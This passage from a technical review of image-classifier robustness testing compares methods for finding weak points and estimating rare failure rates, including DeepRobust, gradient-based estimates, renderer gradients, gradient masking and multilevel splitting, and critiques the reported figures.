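where $p_i$ is the share of the answers that name class $i$. If all the answers agree, $S$ is 1. If 12 name a bird and 3 an aeroplane, $S$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The tool flags the image as a weak point when $S$ is not above a threshold, so it never needs to know the right answer for the test image.

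DeepRobust-W reads the activations in the second-to-last layer from a single forward pass. A small separate network, trained on images whose neighbour accuracy is known, then classifies the test image as strong or weak. This can work because weak points tend to be close to the boundary between classes. Zhong and colleagues measured this closeness by dividing an image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other centre. At the 0.50 cutoff, this ratio averaged 0.96 for weak points and 0.58 for strong ones in one CIFAR-10 network.

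The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are weak points) with recall (the share of weak points that the tool flags). The table shows their averages over the nine pairs. The confidence baseline flags an image if the network's top score for it is low, and the random baseline flags as many images as the tool does.

| Method | Passes per test image | Access | F1, cutoff 0.75 | F1, cutoff 0.50 |
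|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-B | 15 | labels | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| DeepRobust-W | 1 | full, plus training data | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Confidence | 1 | scores | 26% | 15% |
| Random | 0 | none | 47% | 18–19% |

DeepRobust-B draws its 15 neighbours from the same rotations and shifts that define a weak point, so it measures a small sample of nearly the same quantity it predicts, whereas DeepRobust-W predicts that quantity from the original image alone. The experiment therefore does not show that labels reveal more than activations do. It also does not test how useful gradients are, because neither tool computes them.

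The confidence baseline is a fairer comparison for DeepRobust-W because both use one pass, and DeepRobust-W's F1 score is about 50 points higher. Part of that gap comes from the baseline's setting, which flags too few images. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, low confidence flagged 1,424 images, about 86% of them correctly, while DeepRobust-W flagged 4,608, about 83% of them correctly. A less strict setting would probably have raised the baseline's F1 score. However, Zhong and colleagues report that many images the network classifies correctly and with high confidence still have poor neighbour accuracy, so no setting would make confidence a reliable guide.

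Both tools do worse at the 0.50 cutoff. One reason is that weak points are rarer there, which lowers the score for random flagging too. DeepRobust-B also has a problem built into its formula. If the network gets a share $p$ of the neighbours right and puts all the others in one wrong class, then

$$S = p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is the same for $p$ and $1 - p$. An image with a neighbour accuracy of 0.3 gets the same $S$ as one with 0.7, namely 0.58, although only the first is a weak point at the 0.50 cutoff. At 0.75 both are weak points, so the confusion does no harm. It returns for images with a neighbour accuracy below 0.25. In the extreme case, the network gives every neighbour the same wrong label, $S$ is 1, and the image looks perfectly strong.

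This also makes their threshold rule fragile. They set the threshold to the highest $S$ among the weak points in a set of labelled images, so a single image with the same wrong label on every neighbour would raise it to 1, and the tool would then flag every test image. The high precision they report shows that this didn't happen, but for new data it would be safer to use a rule that doesn't let one image determine the threshold.

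DeepRobust-W needs only one forward pass per test image, but it requires a lot of computation before the first test. Zhong and colleagues generated 50 neighbours for every training image, which for CIFAR-10 means 2.55 million forward passes. Saving 14 passes per test image makes up for this after about 182,000 test images. DeepRobust-B needs labelled images only to set one threshold, so a much smaller set should be enough.

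The activations have a clearer advantage in regression. Zhong and colleagues also tested DeepRobust-W on three models that steer a simulated car, with rain and fog in place of rotations, and it reached an average F1 score of 58.2% at the 0.75 cutoff. DeepRobust-B doesn't work there because two predicted steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so every image gets the same $S$. Replacing $S$ with the spread of the predicted angles would be an obvious fix and would still need only outputs. However, Zhong and colleagues also consider trying several variants of each image too slow for a moving car, and the fix would still require those variants.

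Other evidence suggests that one pass through a network can reveal a weak point. *Not all Views are Created Equal* trained classifiers to recognise unstable views from a model's features for a single image. The classifiers were right 81–96% of the time on the rendered products and 71–77% of the time on real photographs. These figures presumably come from roughly balanced sets of views, since a classifier that always answered "stable" would be right on about 97% of all views. The results on photographs are probably the better guide to practice.

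### Weak points from gradients

DeepRobust leaves open whether a gradient can identify weak points. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested this directly. Their variations are random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, and they estimate the probability that the network's answer stays the same. Let $g(x)$ be the margin, the raw output for the predicted class minus the raw output for a competing class. With only two classes, their estimate is

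$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g(x)\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The margin divided by the length of its gradient is the approximate distance to the boundary between the classes. If the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 10, the boundary is about 0.2 away. With $\sigma = 0.1$ that is two standard deviations, and the answer stays the same about 97.7% of the time. With more classes, the formula has to avoid counting noise twice when it crosses two boundaries at once, so it uses a normal distribution with one dimension for each competing class.

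The formula is exact for a linear network, but for a nonlinear one it is an approximation that gets worse as the noise grows. Han and colleagues therefore also propose a version that averages the margin and its gradient over several noisy copies of the image. This version was more accurate in their experiments and needed only five copies, while plain sampling took about 10,000 to converge. The times below are for 50 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18 on a graphics processor.

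| Estimator | Noisy copies per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 19 min 56 s |
| Gradient at the image itself | none | 2 s |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 5 | 6 s |

By these times, the gradient methods are about 600 and 200 times faster than sampling. The paper's text instead gives factors of 35 and 17. The table is easier to believe because a count of passes agrees with it. Each of the five copies needs one forward pass and nine backward passes, one for each competing class. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to 50 forward passes, and 10,000 divided by 50 is 200.

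The size of this saving depends on the precision the tester needs. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated share is at most 0.005, but finding images with a share below 0.75 rarely takes that much precision. Fifty random copies use the same computation as the averaged gradient method and give a standard error of at most 0.07, which is enough for any image that isn't close to the cutoff. Sampling is also unbiased, whereas averaging more copies doesn't remove the error from treating the network as linear.

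The size of the variations matters at least as much. Han and colleagues found that their estimates were most accurate for small noise, and stayed accurate over a wider range in networks trained to have small gradients. Such networks behave more like linear functions. A 30° rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so a linear approximation at the original image is unlikely to predict neighbour accuracy as DeepRobust defines it.

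The same approximation misses holes. At the centre of the box with the failing disc, the score is level and the gradient is zero, so the estimate from that point would be 100%. Averaging over five copies makes detecting the hole only slightly more likely, because five points drawn evenly from the box all miss the disc about 90% of the time.

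## When gradients mislead the search

The case for searching with gradients depends on the score having a gradient in the parameters the tester varies, the software computing it correctly, and the gradient leading to the nearest failure. These assumptions usually hold when the tester varies pixels. When the tester varies scene parameters such as camera angle, any of them can be false, and in two experiments from 2017 and 2018 random guesses found more failures than a gradient search did.

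### Jumps in the image

A standard renderer finds which triangles of a 3D model cover each pixel and shows the one closest to the camera. Suppose a plain grey object is in front of a white background. As the camera turns, a pixel near the object's outline switches from white to grey at one angle. Its colour is constant on either side, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the switch, where no derivative exists. A backward pass through this renderer would return a slope of zero, even though the outline is moving and the score may be changing. Ordinary renderers are differentiable almost everywhere, as *GenDR* (2022) points out, but this doesn't make their gradients meaningful. Real objects also have shading and texture, which change smoothly, so in practice the gradient is usually nonzero but leaves out the effect of the moving outline.

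*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) analyses the same problem in physics simulators, where contact between objects causes jumps. It shows that these jumps bias gradients averaged over random samples, but not slopes estimated from function values alone.

For example, suppose the score is 0.9 up to some camera angle and 0.1 beyond it, and consider a 10° window centred on the jump. The score falls by 0.8 across the window, so the average slope is −0.08 per degree. Averaging gradients at random angles in the window gives zero, however many angles you sample. Comparing the scores at the two ends gives the correct slope with two forward passes.

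Replacing the jump with a steep slope makes the averaged gradient correct in principle but doesn't help much in practice. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 0.01°, its gradient there is −80 per degree, and only one random angle in a thousand lands on the slope. A tester who averages 100 gradients gets zero about 90% of the time. Otherwise the result is usually −0.8, ten times too steep. The paper calls this "empirical bias".

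Estimates from function values are often noisy, so the paper proposes combining them with gradient estimates, relying on gradients far from jumps and on function values near them. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), starts from the same trade-off between bias and noise.

### An approximate gradient

Hamdi and Ghanem computed their gradients with the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Kato and colleagues introduced in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (2017). It draws images in the standard way, so a pixel's colour jumps when an edge crosses it. On the backward pass, it uses an approximate gradient, calculated as if the colour changed gradually while the edge moved towards the pixel. This gives a useful direction for moving the edge, but it isn't the derivative of the image that the network receives.

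*Soft Rasterizer* (2019), which proposes a rival renderer, points out that this gradient is missing for triangles hidden behind others and for the depth of any triangle. If a cup's handle is just out of sight, for example, turning the camera a few degrees may bring it into view and change the score, but the gradient contains no information about the handle.

These errors probably did little harm in the box-growing experiments, because at $\beta = 0.0009$ the gradient hardly affects the bounds. They would matter more at the larger values of $\beta$ that OIR_W needs in order to stop at shallow valleys.

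*Soft Rasterizer* smooths the image itself, so that hidden and distant triangles also receive gradients. These gradients are correct for a slightly blurred image, so the tester should check any failure on a sharp one. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, 2018) presents a renderer with analytic gradients for lighting and geometry. According to *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), that renderer's changes to the geometry had to be tiny so that the same points stayed visible. This avoids the jumps but rules out the large rotations that a viewpoint test needs.

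### Gradient steps against random guesses

Flat images are easier to differentiate than 3D scenes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Interpolating between pixels let them compute gradients for the angle and the two shifts, so their experiment mainly tests the premise about direction.

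Their gradient search started from a random transformation and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. They compared it with the worst of 10 random transformations and with a grid of 775 combinations, made from 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each search, so a lower figure means a better search. The networks had standard training. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

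| Search | Computation per image, in forward passes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | about 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on all three collections, using about a fortieth of the computation. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did no better than a single random transformation, which is its starting point. This is surprisingly bad, because even on a bumpy landscape, small steps uphill should usually raise the network's loss (a measure of its error) above its starting value. The steps may have been too long for such a bumpy landscape. A better-tuned search would probably have found more failures, but it would have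 to improve enormously to match the ten guesses on CIFAR-10.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the loss. When they plotted it against rotation and shift, they found many low peaks where a search can get stuck and, on MNIST, large flat areas. A network often failed over several separate ranges of angles. Random guesses work well because the network fails on many transformations of many images. If it fails on 20% of an image's transformations, ten random guesses find at least one failure 89% of the time.

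*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid finds the most failures. On some networks it also tested a finer grid of 7,500 transformations. Accuracy was only slightly lower, so the coarser grid had missed few failures.

### Why pixels are different

Gradient attacks on pixels use the same kind of local information and usually succeed, because a tiny change in every pixel adds up. Take a colour image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and assume that the score changes by 0.001 on average per unit of change in one value. Changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction then lowers the score by

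$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5,$$

more than enough to take it from 1 to 0 if the slopes stay the same. Each value has moved by only 1% of its range, so the slopes measured at the start are likely to be roughly right for the whole distance.

With only a few scene parameters, there is no such accumulation, and a search may have to move tens of degrees to reach a failure. In an invented example, the angle has a 60° range, the score rises and falls every 5°, and the network fails only in one interval 6° wide. From most starting angles, the gradient leads into a nearby dip where the score is lower but the answer is still right. It leads to the failure only from angles inside the failing interval or on the slopes next to it, which together span about 11°. A gradient search therefore succeeds from 18% of starting angles, while a single random guess succeeds 10% of the time. If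 the gradient search takes 20 steps, it uses as much computation as 40 random guesses, which find the failure 98.5% of the time.

The usual remedy for getting stuck is to restart the search from new random points. In this example, restarts don't pay with one parameter, but they could with many. If the failure is 6° wide in each of $n$ parameters, and the slopes around it widen the target to 11°, the advantage per attempt is

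$$\left(\frac{11}{6}\right)^n \approx 1.83^n.$$

This is larger than 40 with seven or more parameters. At seven, the gradient search needs about 5.7 million forward passes per success, while random guessing needs 10 million. The crossover depends on the shape of the bumps, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows why a comparison with three parameters doesn't establish which method is more efficient with thirty.

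Another possible remedy is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by a pixel attack and may make its slopes more regular. Engstrom and colleagues found that it made gradient steps more effective on CIFAR-10 but less effective on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the steps reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 58% at a random start to 33%, but did not reduce the standard network's accuracy. On MNIST, they reduced accuracy by 7 points, compared with 14 on the standard network. Ten random guesses still reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy further, to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on MNIST.

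### Searching for object poses

Alcorn and colleagues tested InceptionV3 on 30 objects, including a school bus and a traffic light, describing each pose with three parameters for rotation and three for position. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of random poses, so finding a failure took almost no searching. They therefore set the harder task of finding a pose that produced a particular wrong answer.

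They chose the 50 most frequent wrong answers for each object and ran each search 50 times per answer. Every run started from the best of a batch of random poses and continued for 100 steps. The table gives medians over all pairs of object and wrong answer.

| Search | Runs that produced the chosen answer | Highest score for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78% | 0.29 |
| Slopes estimated from scores | 92% | 0.41 |
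| Slopes from the Neural Mesh Renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The estimated slopes clearly contained useful information, but the two searches had the same number of steps and used very different numbers of forward passes. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its cosine and sine, which gave them nine numbers to vary, and they changed each number in both directions. This took 18 forward passes per step, or 1,800 per run, compared with 100 for random search. Each search also began with a batch of 300 passes, bringing the totals to 2,100 and 400. If random tries are independent, a random search that succeeds 78% of the time with 400 passes would succeed more than 99% of the time with 2,100. With equal computation, random search might therefore have had the higher hit rate, although following slopes could still have produced higher scores.

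The differentiable renderer's gradients seem to be inaccurate, since the search that used estimated slopes did much better. However, Alcorn and colleagues caution that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the searches used different renderers with slightly different lighting and surface detail. They add that estimated slopes also did better when both searches used the differentiable renderer. That would be fairer evidence against its gradients, but they give no figures. The differentiable renderer was also several orders of magnitude slower than the standard one.

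The results in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) seem to favour gradients. With a differentiable renderer, the attack changed the network's answer on 94% of images for AlexNet and 95% for ResNet-34. With Blender, a renderer without gradients, the attack used slopes estimated from scores and succeeded on only 14 of 102 for AlexNet and 6 of 102 for ResNet-34.

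But the two attacks changed different parameters. The gradient attack could change the lighting and material, and could also tilt the object's surface separately at every pixel. This gave it about 400,000 numbers to vary for the surface alone, which makes it similar to a pixel attack. When the gradient attack could change only the lighting, it succeeded on 30% of images for AlexNet and 14% for ResNet-34. The attack through Blender had 14 parameters for the lighting and the object's position, rotation and colour.

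The missing gradients were probably not the main obstacle. When Zeng and colleagues used the same score-based method on pixels, with the same number of steps, it succeeded on 99 of the 102 images for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34. In the scene, the attack also had to keep the image nearly unchanged, and even a small rotation changes many pixels.

All these experiments used old networks, so the exact success rates may not apply to current models. But the difficulty with jumps comes from rendering, so a newer classifier doesn't remove it.

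### Masked gradients

A gradient can also be useless because the network's output is flat where its internal values are not. The most common cause is saturation. With two classes, let $m$ be the margin between their raw outputs. The score and its slope are

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = f(1-f)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}.$$

At a margin of 5, the factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.0066, so the slope of the score is less than 1% of the slope of the margin. At a margin of 20, the factor is about two billionths. The score is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the computed gradient can be exactly zero. A tester can avoid this by searching on the margin instead of the score. In InceptionV3's very confident areas, the margin might start to fall well before the score does, which would give earlier warning of a hole.

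Other networks lack useful gradients, by design or by accident. If a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow even though the failures are still there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the defences they examined relied on such effects, and they broke most of those. One of their methods keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. The Neural Mesh Renderer does much the same with the jumps at object edges.

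Because of masking, a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness. AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, therefore includes Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it lowers the margin. Square Attack uses no gradients, so flat or misleading ones can't stop it. If it finds failures that the gradient attacks missed, the tester knows that the gradients guided the search poorly, but not why. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, trying ten random rotations would have revealed the same problem, though the cause there was a bumpy loss rather than masking.

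Masking also affects methods that use gradients to estimate how large a safe region is. CLEVER, a robustness score published in 2018, starts from a sound inequality. Let $g(x_0)$ be the margin at the reference input and $L$ the largest length of the margin's gradient anywhere in a ball around it. The margin can't fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance, so within the ball there is no failure closer than

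$$r = \frac{g(x_0)}{L}.$$

$L$ is hard to find. CLEVER estimates it by computing gradients at random points in the ball, then using extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest gradient lengths in the sample to the largest in the ball.

The result is only an estimate, and an underestimate of $L$ makes the region look larger than it is. Suppose the margin is 2 and the estimate of $L$ is 10, which gives a radius of 0.2, but the gradient has length 100 in a zone that fills a millionth of the ball. A sample of 50,000 random points misses this zone about 95% of the time. If the zone starts 0.05 from the reference input and the margin falls steeply across it, the network can fail at a distance of 0.07, well inside the supposedly safe radius.

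Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, pointed out that masked gradients make this problem much worse. In the network that rounds its pixels, almost every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of $L$ is zero and the radius is infinite. A function with jumps has no finite $L$, so the inequality doesn't apply to this network, but the tester can't tell this from the sampled gradients. CLEVER can still be useful for comparing networks with smooth outputs, but its radius is not a guarantee.

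### Defences against estimated gradients

Masking by rounding spoils the gradients that a white-box tester computes. More recent defences try to spoil those that a black-box tester estimates from queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged but alters the scores it returns. It uses the network's true gradients to choose new scores whose slopes point in a different direction, while keeping the top answer the same. This adds about 15% to the time per query.

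Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 88% to 4% when the attack limited the overall size of the change, and from 99% to 31% when it limited the change in each pixel.

Their explanation, that the defence slows gradient estimation, is less convincing than these figures. It works best if the altered slope and the true slope are more than 90° apart, so that following one means moving against the other. On ten ImageNet images, they measured average angles between 24.5° and 84.4°, many of them near 50°. At 50°, a small step in the altered direction still makes 64% of the progress of the same step in the true direction. The defence also seems to have some other effect, because successful attacks under the limit on overall size took 21 queries on average with it and 466 without it. The attack therefore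 seems either to succeed almost at once or to get stuck.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to get round defences. The better one succeeded on 30% of ImageNet images with a vision transformer, compared with 34% for the ordinary Square Attack in their main experiment, so it probably wasn't a demanding test. The other averages repeated answers to remove random noise, which doesn't help here because this defence returns the same answer every time. A search that uses only labels would be a better test, because the defence never changes the top answer and so can't affect the search. They didn't test any attacks of this kind.

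For the same reason, a tester who counts failures over a grid of rotations can ignore the defence, but one who needs the scores can't. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the changes to all the class scores added up to 0.58 on average and 1.25 at most. Both totals exceed the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the scores afterwards. Since the scores still add up to 1, a total change of 0.58 means that one class can gain or lose up to 0.29. That error is far too large for checking whether the mean score in a box is at least 0.98, and it could also make the bounds in OIR_B wrong.

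The defence would also interfere with the two-query check of developer-supplied gradients, because a correct gradient of the original classifier wouldn't predict how the altered scores change. An auditor who wants to grow boxes or check gradients should therefore ask the developer to switch off such a defence during the test.

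## Estimating how often a network fails inside a region

A tester who requires a network to be correct in a stated share of cases needs to know $p$, the probability that it misclassifies a random point of the region. A search for failures doesn't measure $p$, because it returns either a failing input or nothing. Even a tiny $p$ can matter if the network processes many inputs. Suppose the region consists of pictures of one scene with random sensor noise, and a camera takes 30 of them per second. With $p = 10^{-6}$, the network misclassifies a picture about once every nine hours.

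Such rare failures matter less when the region covers only a few scene parameters. In a box 60° wide in azimuth and elevation, a patch that fills a millionth of the area is 0.06° across. The neural-network experiments below mostly add noise to pixels rather than vary scene parameters.

### How far plain sampling goes

The simplest estimate of $p$ is the share of failures among $N$ random points. Its relative error (the standard deviation divided by $p$) is

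$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

For the disc-shaped hole that 136 random points are likely to hit, $p$ is 0.0218, and estimating $p$ to within 10% takes about 4,500 forward passes. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the same relative precision requires about $10^8$ passes, or 28 hours at 1,000 images per second. At $p = 10^{-9}$, it requires three years.

The formula doesn't contain the number of parameters, so plain sampling, unlike a search over corners or a grid, needs as many passes for two scene parameters as for 150,528 pixel values. Plain sampling also needs only labels.

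A tester who only wants to know that $p$ is small can stop much earlier. If the network gets all $N$ random points right, $p$ is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Three million correct answers are therefore enough to conclude, at that confidence, that $p$ is below about $10^{-6}$. Measuring a $p$ of that size would take about thirty times as many passes.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

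Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951, replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Let $m(x)$ be the margin in raw outputs between the right class and its strongest competitor at an input $x$. The network fails where $m(x) \le 0$. For a series of falling thresholds $t_1 > t_2 > \dots > t_K = 0$,

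$$p = P(m \le t_1)\; P(m \le t_2 \mid m \le t_1) \cdots P(m \le 0 \mid m \le t_{K-1}).$$

The method sets the thresholds as it runs, so that each factor is about one in ten. The following invented example has six levels.

1. Draw 1,000 random points from the region, run the network on each, and sort them by margin. Suppose the 100th lowest margin is 9. Then $t_1 = 9$, and the first factor is 0.1.
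2. Discard the 900 points with larger margins, and copy the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy in a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above 9. After enough steps, the copies have spread out over the part of the region where the margin is at most 9.
4. Sort the points again and take the 100th lowest margin, say 7, as the next threshold. Continue in this way until the threshold reaches 0.

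If the thresholds are 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one point in ten meets the threshold at each level, the estimate is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. The last factor is usually not exactly 0.1. For example, it is 0.3 if 300 of the 1,000 points fail at the last level. With 250 moves per level, the example takes about 1.25 million passes through the network.

Each factor has its own sampling error, and these errors accumulate. If the moves make the points independent, the relative error after $K$ levels is about $\sqrt{9K/N}$, or 23% in the example. Reducing the error to 10% takes $N = 900K$ points. The table compares the forward passes needed for that accuracy.

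| $p$ | Plain sampling | Splitting, 250 moves per level |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 9,900 | 450,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 million | 2.7 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 6.8 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 16 million |
| $10^{-12}$ | 100 trillion | 30 million |

Splitting wastes computation when failures are common. It becomes more efficient than plain sampling when the failure probability falls to somewhere between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, and its advantage grows very quickly as failures become rarer.

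Splitting needs scores as well as labels, because the label stays the same at every point until the network fails. The scores are enough without the raw outputs, because the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores. An interface that rounds scores to a few decimals would prevent this calculation, because a competing score of 0.00001 would appear as zero.

### What Webb and colleagues found

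The sampler in these experiments is a random walk that uses no gradients. It adjusts its step size to accept roughly 23% of proposed moves. Webb and colleagues suggest gradient-based moves as a possible improvement.

Their most reliable test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled which of 500 claims about the network's behaviour in particular regions were true, and the network could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ points found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting with 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per level found violations for all 172. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328, but they could not have returned anything else, because they count only the violations they find.

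A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage when failures are common, because plain sampling then needs far fewer than $10^{10}$ points.

On larger networks, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both to work. One of these networks was a DenseNet with about two million weights, trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many inputs as MNIST images, and splitting needed more moves per level on them to reach similar accuracy. The number of inputs does affect splitting, then, because the random walk takes longer to spread out when there are more of them.

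Webb and colleagues also tracked $p$ while training a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Training made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, the failure rate began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. A search that only reports whether a failure exists could miss both trends.

### Moves that follow the gradient

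In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), the sampler uses gradients to choose its moves. Hard thresholds don't suit this, because a point's weight drops from one to zero at the threshold. The sampler instead gives every point the weight

$$e^{-\beta V(x)}, \qquad V(x) = \max(m(x),\, 0).$$

At $\beta = 0$ all points have the same weight. As $\beta$ grows, points with large margins lose weight, until only failures are left. If $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, a failing point keeps a weight of 1, a point with a margin of 2 drops to 0.37, and one with a margin of 10 drops to 0.007. The estimate is again a product,

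$$p = \prod_k \mathbb{E}_k\!\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over points distributed according to the weights at $\beta_k$. Each factor does the same job as a one-in-ten step in splitting.

Tit and colleagues first rewrite the noise so that every coordinate of $x$ has a standard normal distribution centred on the reference input. In the simpler version of their method, the proposed move from a point that hasn't yet failed is

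$$x' = x - \frac{h^2}{2}\big(x + \beta\,\nabla m(x)\big) + h\,\xi,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random normal noise. The gradient term pushes the point towards lower margins, and the term in $x$ pulls it back towards the centre, where noise is most likely to fall. The sampler then accepts or rejects the move with a probability that keeps the points correctly distributed. Because of this check, an inaccurate gradient makes the sampler slower but doesn't bias the result, provided it makes enough moves. A second version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, takes several gradient steps before each check.

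The gradient matters because a random step in many dimensions goes mostly in irrelevant directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random step of length 1 typically moves the point only about 1/28 along the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

### The test with and without gradients

Tit and colleagues compared both gradient versions with a random walk that used the same weights and with Webb and colleagues' own program. They counted each gradient as two calls to the network, which is about right for an input gradient.

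The first test used a linear function whose failure probability is known. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the gradient methods were more accurate with few calls, but the difference vanished with more calls. At $p = 10^{-12}$, they were clearly better across the whole range of roughly 20,000 to 400,000 calls. However, a linear function is the best possible case for gradients. Han and colleagues' formula, which divides the margin by the length of its gradient, would give the exact answer for this function from one forward and one backward pass.

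The table summarises the tests on neural networks. For MNIST, the reference values come from a much longer run of the gradient method. The paper also plots a reference value for each ImageNet network.

| Network | Reference $p$ | Random walk, same weights | Splitting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise up to 0.15 | $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$ | too low with few moves | too low below 500 moves per level |
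| MNIST, noise up to 0.18 | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | less bias, but more scatter | too low with few moves |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | $3.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | clearly too low | too low |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | more scatter | zero at every setting |

On the rarest MNIST failures, the gradient methods came close to the reference with 5 moves per level. Their ImageNet runs used roughly 10,000 to 400,000 calls. Plain sampling would need about $3 \times 10^{12}$ passes to measure the MobileNetV2 failures to within 10%.

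The comparison with the splitting program is not entirely fair. On the rarest MNIST failures, Tit and colleagues gave the program only 8 or 16 points in the runs with 200 or more moves per level. Keeping the best tenth of 16 points leaves one or two, so nearly all the points at the next level are copies of the same one. With so few points, the estimates are bound to vary widely. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points for small networks and 300 for their largest.

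The random walk with the same weights is a much better comparison, because it differs from the gradient methods only in how it proposes moves. It still did worse for a given number of calls, even when backward passes were counted as calls. This is stronger evidence that gradients help than anything in the box-growing experiments, at least for very rare failures under pixel noise. The ImageNet results come from only two images, one for each network, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

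The MNIST reference values also lack an independent check. Plain sampling could have checked the values for the more common failures with about 600 million passes through the network. Webb and colleagues ran 5 billion passes through a slightly larger network in about twenty minutes.

### Recent methods without gradients

Engineers have the same problem with simulations of buildings and machines, which often provide no gradients. The sampler in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) deliberately draws too many points near the failures, then corrects for this by weighting them. If it draws failing points 1,000 times as often as they would naturally occur, each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. To find the failures, it first moves a few hundred points outwards from the centre. Its later moves use the same formula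 as the random walk in Tit and colleagues' comparison, so its efficiency must come from the search for starting points and the weighting.

In *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model that takes little compute to run to a limited number of simulation runs. They use this model's gradients, instead of the simulation's, to find the few directions that matter most.

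The table gives results from mathematical test functions and engineering models, none of them neural networks. The last column shows how many runs plain sampling would need to reach the same relative error.

| Problem | $p$ | Method | Runs | Relative error | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-storey building, 102 inputs | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | Eshra and Papakonstantinou | 7,540 | 22% | 17 million |
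| Same | same | Subset Simulation, a form of splitting | 11,470 | 30% | 9 million |
| Quadratic function, 100 inputs | $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | Breaz and colleagues | 978 | 18% | 4.7 million |
| Same | same | Sequential importance sampling | 24,000 | 34% | 1.3 million |
| Steel truss, 10 inputs | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | Breaz and colleagues | 1,760 | 14% | 5 billion |
| Same | same | Sequential importance sampling | 25,000 | 111% | 80 million |

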